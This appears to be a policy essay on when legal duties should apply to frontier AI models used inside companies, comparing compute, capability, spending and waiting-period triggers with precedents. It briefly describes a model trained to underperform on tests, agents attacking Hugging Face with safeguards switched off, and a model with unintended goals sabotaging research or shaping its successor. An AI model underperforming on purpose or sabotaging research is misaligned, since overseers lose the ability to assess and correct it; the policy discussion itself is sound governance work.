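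A company could even train its model to do badly on the test. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested skill and by having AI search the company's research records. METR has called for better forecasts, made before training, of a model's capabilities. These could trigger a duty earlier than a test can, though the company would probably write them.

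The third option is to base duties on what the model does inside the company. Under Kwon and Casper's version, duties would begin when a system does consequential work that the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. The last condition would have covered OpenAI's test in July 2026, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The weakness is that this trigger depends on how the company describes its own work. It could call a research assistant an "experiment" for months, and officials would need internal logs or a whistleblower to prove otherwise.

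Lawmakers could instead count the operations a company uses to run a model after training. Kwon and Casper think this total would be harder to manipulate, and it would limit how long a company could run a model before meeting security rules. But the total may not track risk. A model that answers millions of questions about holiday entitlement could use far more computing power than one that finds a single serious flaw in an operating system.

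Any such count also depends on knowing about all the company's computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors effectively. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the type, model and hours of chip time for every job, for auditors to check. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

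Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of its characteristics and covers all its risky activities. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can check spending, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. Unlike the revenue test in California's SB 53, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

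Entity-based regulation can also address dangers that do not come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A thief could also steal a training method without accessing any model.

A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among affiliates or labelling it as something else, so the law would have to count related companies together. Even then, the law would not cover a very efficient laboratory that spent $900 million. It would also need a second trigger to identify which models had just become dangerous, because the spending threshold would only show officials which companies to supervise.

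### Models that change every day

A trigger that works once may not work again when the model changes. Kwon and Casper warn that daily changes to an internal model can add up even if the company treats each one as minor.

Whether gradual improvement in a model triggers a legal duty can depend on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose a developer must repeat its assessment when a model's score on an agreed test rises by 10%, and the score rises by 1% a day. If the developer compares each day's score with the previous day's, it never has to repeat the assessment, even though the score rises by about 82% in 60 days. If it compares each score with that of the last version it assessed, it must repeat the assessment on day 10.

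A test score can also miss changes outside the weights. The same model becomes riskier when engineers let it change the company's live software or direct a hundred other agents. One assessed model can also become several if one team trains a copy to find security flaws and another trains a copy to design chips. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by listing new tools and extra computing power as reasons to update an assessment, but the provider judges whether the change is large enough to require an update.

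Kwon and Casper propose continuous oversight as an alternative. Companies would keep records of every modification, test and incident, which inspectors could use to work out what a model could do on a particular date. This method costs more than an annual report, and the inspectors would need enough expertise to understand the records.

### Proposals for internal use and waiting periods

Stix and colleagues addressed their 2025 recommendations mainly to AI developers. They recommended that developers extend their safety policies to internal deployment, specify which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what purposes, and set up a body to oversee those decisions. They also wanted developers to share more information with governments. These duties would begin with internal deployment, so they depend on someone recognising that it has begun.

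A more recent proposal replaces that judgment with a waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests requiring developers to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. It changes if anyone changes the weights, so the auditor can later check which version the company is running without holding a copy.

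The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. With that baseline, many small changes would still trigger the rule once they added up to a substantial one. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

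Under this proposal, a developer could keep training during the wait. annawang worried that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Because training could continue, the rule would delay the use of new versions more than it would stop it. If a company filed a new checkpoint every day, its staff could, after an initial wait, always use a version that was 10 days old. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tools connected to the model, so the law would need a separate rule for those.

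In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a longer but narrower wait (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei would also require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either one.

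Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless".

Two weeks is short even for testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 60-day wait would normally leave enough time, but annawang's initial 10 days and Anthropic's 14 would not.

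The effect on the speed of AI progress also looks modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. The delay is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by roughly 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

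The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer delay for AI research. Companies could not use a model to conduct or assist that research until at least nine months after it finished training, though they could sell it or use it for other work in the meantime. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would examine what its models were doing and decide whether the work counted as AI research. The group argues that the delay would postpone when an AI system could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

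Another of the options would make companies use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving little for making models more capable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider limits on research computing about as good as delays, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A limit slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect later, when new models would otherwise speed up research the most.

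### Precedents from other fields

Governments already regulate some dangerous things before anyone sells them. In the United States, a company generally needs a licence just to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, and the security rules become stricter as the quantity grows. Two kilograms of plutonium is enough to trigger the strictest rules. Inspectors can measure the material and compare it with the company's records, so they may notice a theft. They could not detect the theft of model weights this way, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Advanced AI chips are more like nuclear material, since they are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count.

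American laboratories must register with the federal government before they possess any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. If an unregistered hospital laboratory identifies one in a patient's sample, it must report it and usually has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. A law could similarly give developers a few days to secure a model after an alarming test. But microbiologists have reliable tests for anthrax and know what it does, whereas a new AI model is not on any list, and the first people able to test it work for the company that would have to report the result.

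The closest precedent for internal use is the EU's directive on genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories, which regulates contained use separately from release into the environment. A laboratory assesses the risk of its work and assigns it to one of four classes. Work in the two most dangerous classes needs the authorities' consent before it starts. If the premises are new to such work, the authorities may take up to 90 days to decide. The comparison fails on containment, because a microbe can stay in a sealed room and still be useful for research, but a coding agent needs access to the company's systems, and sometimes to the internet, to do its job.

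An American drug trial can normally begin 30 days after the company submits its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The volunteers know about the main risks and agree to take them, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An internal model may also change several times in 30 days, while a drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find banks a better comparison for this reason. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, while a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. They therefore favour supervising the whole company, as bank regulators do. None of these precedents settles how long an AI developer should wait, but waits of 30 to 90 days are already normal for some research. In those cases an authority can also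 refuse permission or object, and a fixed waiting period alone would not give it that power.

### One model and two versions

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0. Its staff start using version A for AI research on day 10, and the developer releases it on day 100, after 90 days of internal use. On day 10, staff also start using version B, which has no safeguards. The developer never releases version B and retires it on day 210, after 200 days of use.

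Assume also that:

- training took more than 10^26 operations, and the developer spent $2 billion on AI research in the previous year;
- tests for dangerous capabilities begin on day 0 and take 20 business days, so the results arrive on day 28 and show that both versions are dangerous;
- running each version takes 5 × 10^23 operations a day, and a duty based on running begins when a version reaches 10^25.

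| Trigger | When the duty begins | Version A: days of internal use without a duty | Version B: days of internal use without a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 100 for A, never for B | 90 | 200 |
| Training compute | Before day 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested capability | Day 28 | 18 | 18 |
| Kind of internal work | Day 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute used to run the model | Day 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's size | Before day 0 | 0 | 0 |

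These figures assume the company is honest. If it tested only version A, a duty based on capability would never begin for version B, and the gap would grow from 18 days to 200. If it described the first month of research as an experiment, the trigger based on internal work would miss 30 days of each version. If it divided version B's work equally among ten slightly different copies and the law counted each copy separately, they would reach the threshold only on day 210, when the company retires them.

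A zero in the table means that a duty exists, but if the duty is only to register, it may not provide much protection. The trigger based on size would never apply to a developer that spent $900 million.

A long enough waiting period would change the schedule. If the developer filed both fingerprints on day 0, a 10-day wait would make no difference, because staff did not plan to start until day 10. Under a 60-day wait, staff could begin research with version A on day 60, 40 days before the public could use it. Under the nine-month rule, they would have to wait until about day 274. By then the public would have had version A for almost six months, and the company would have retired version B without using it for AI research.

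### Objections to earlier duties

Earlier duties could slow the research that makes AI safer. OpenAI found new kinds of failure in one model only during limited internal use, and a ban on such use would have delayed the discovery. The waiting periods therefore exempt some safety work, but the exemption is hard to define. A method that makes an agent follow long instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and improve the product. The AI Futures Project would accept exemptions for safety research only if they did not make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

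Its proposed limits on computing power suggest a way around the problem. If companies had to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, they would have little reason to hide commercial work in it, because they would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

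A second objection is that a country or company that waits will fall behind its rivals. A law covering every American developer would largely remove this problem within the United States, but voluntary action does not. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of competitive pressure.

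The comparison with China is harder. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power, which should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack also considers what could go wrong, including a failure of export controls. On these figures, a wait of 60 or 90 days seems unlikely to erase the American lead. A nine-month delay would be riskier, and the AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

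Critics can also object that nobody can say exactly when an experiment becomes real use or when ordinary programming becomes AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that laws often use rough substitutes for what they are meant to control. A speed limit, for example, applies to careful drivers too. Lawmakers could use a clear event, such as filing a fingerprint, as the trigger in most cases and leave auditors to judge the rest. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, though so far this is only a prediction.

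The last objection comes from people who want stricter rules. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that safety measures can do harm if they delay a model's release but not its internal use. The public and most of the government then know less about what AI can do, while the company uses its best model to build a better one. A model with unintended goals could shape its successor long before anyone tests the successor for release. The essay suggests that release-based duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could widen the gap between internal use and public release.

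Early release also has risks, as the essay acknowledges. Criminals could use a powerful model for cyberattacks, and rival developers could copy its abilities or use it in their own research. Anthropic had a good reason to give Claude Mythos Preview first to companies that could repair the flaws it found. The essay still argues that Anthropic should probably have released the model soon after training.

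The argument supports regulating internal use at least as early as release, and some writers would require release to come first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, so that a developer could not gain a research advantage from a model it kept secret. Anthropic's pause on general releases widens the gap between its internal and public models, but the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
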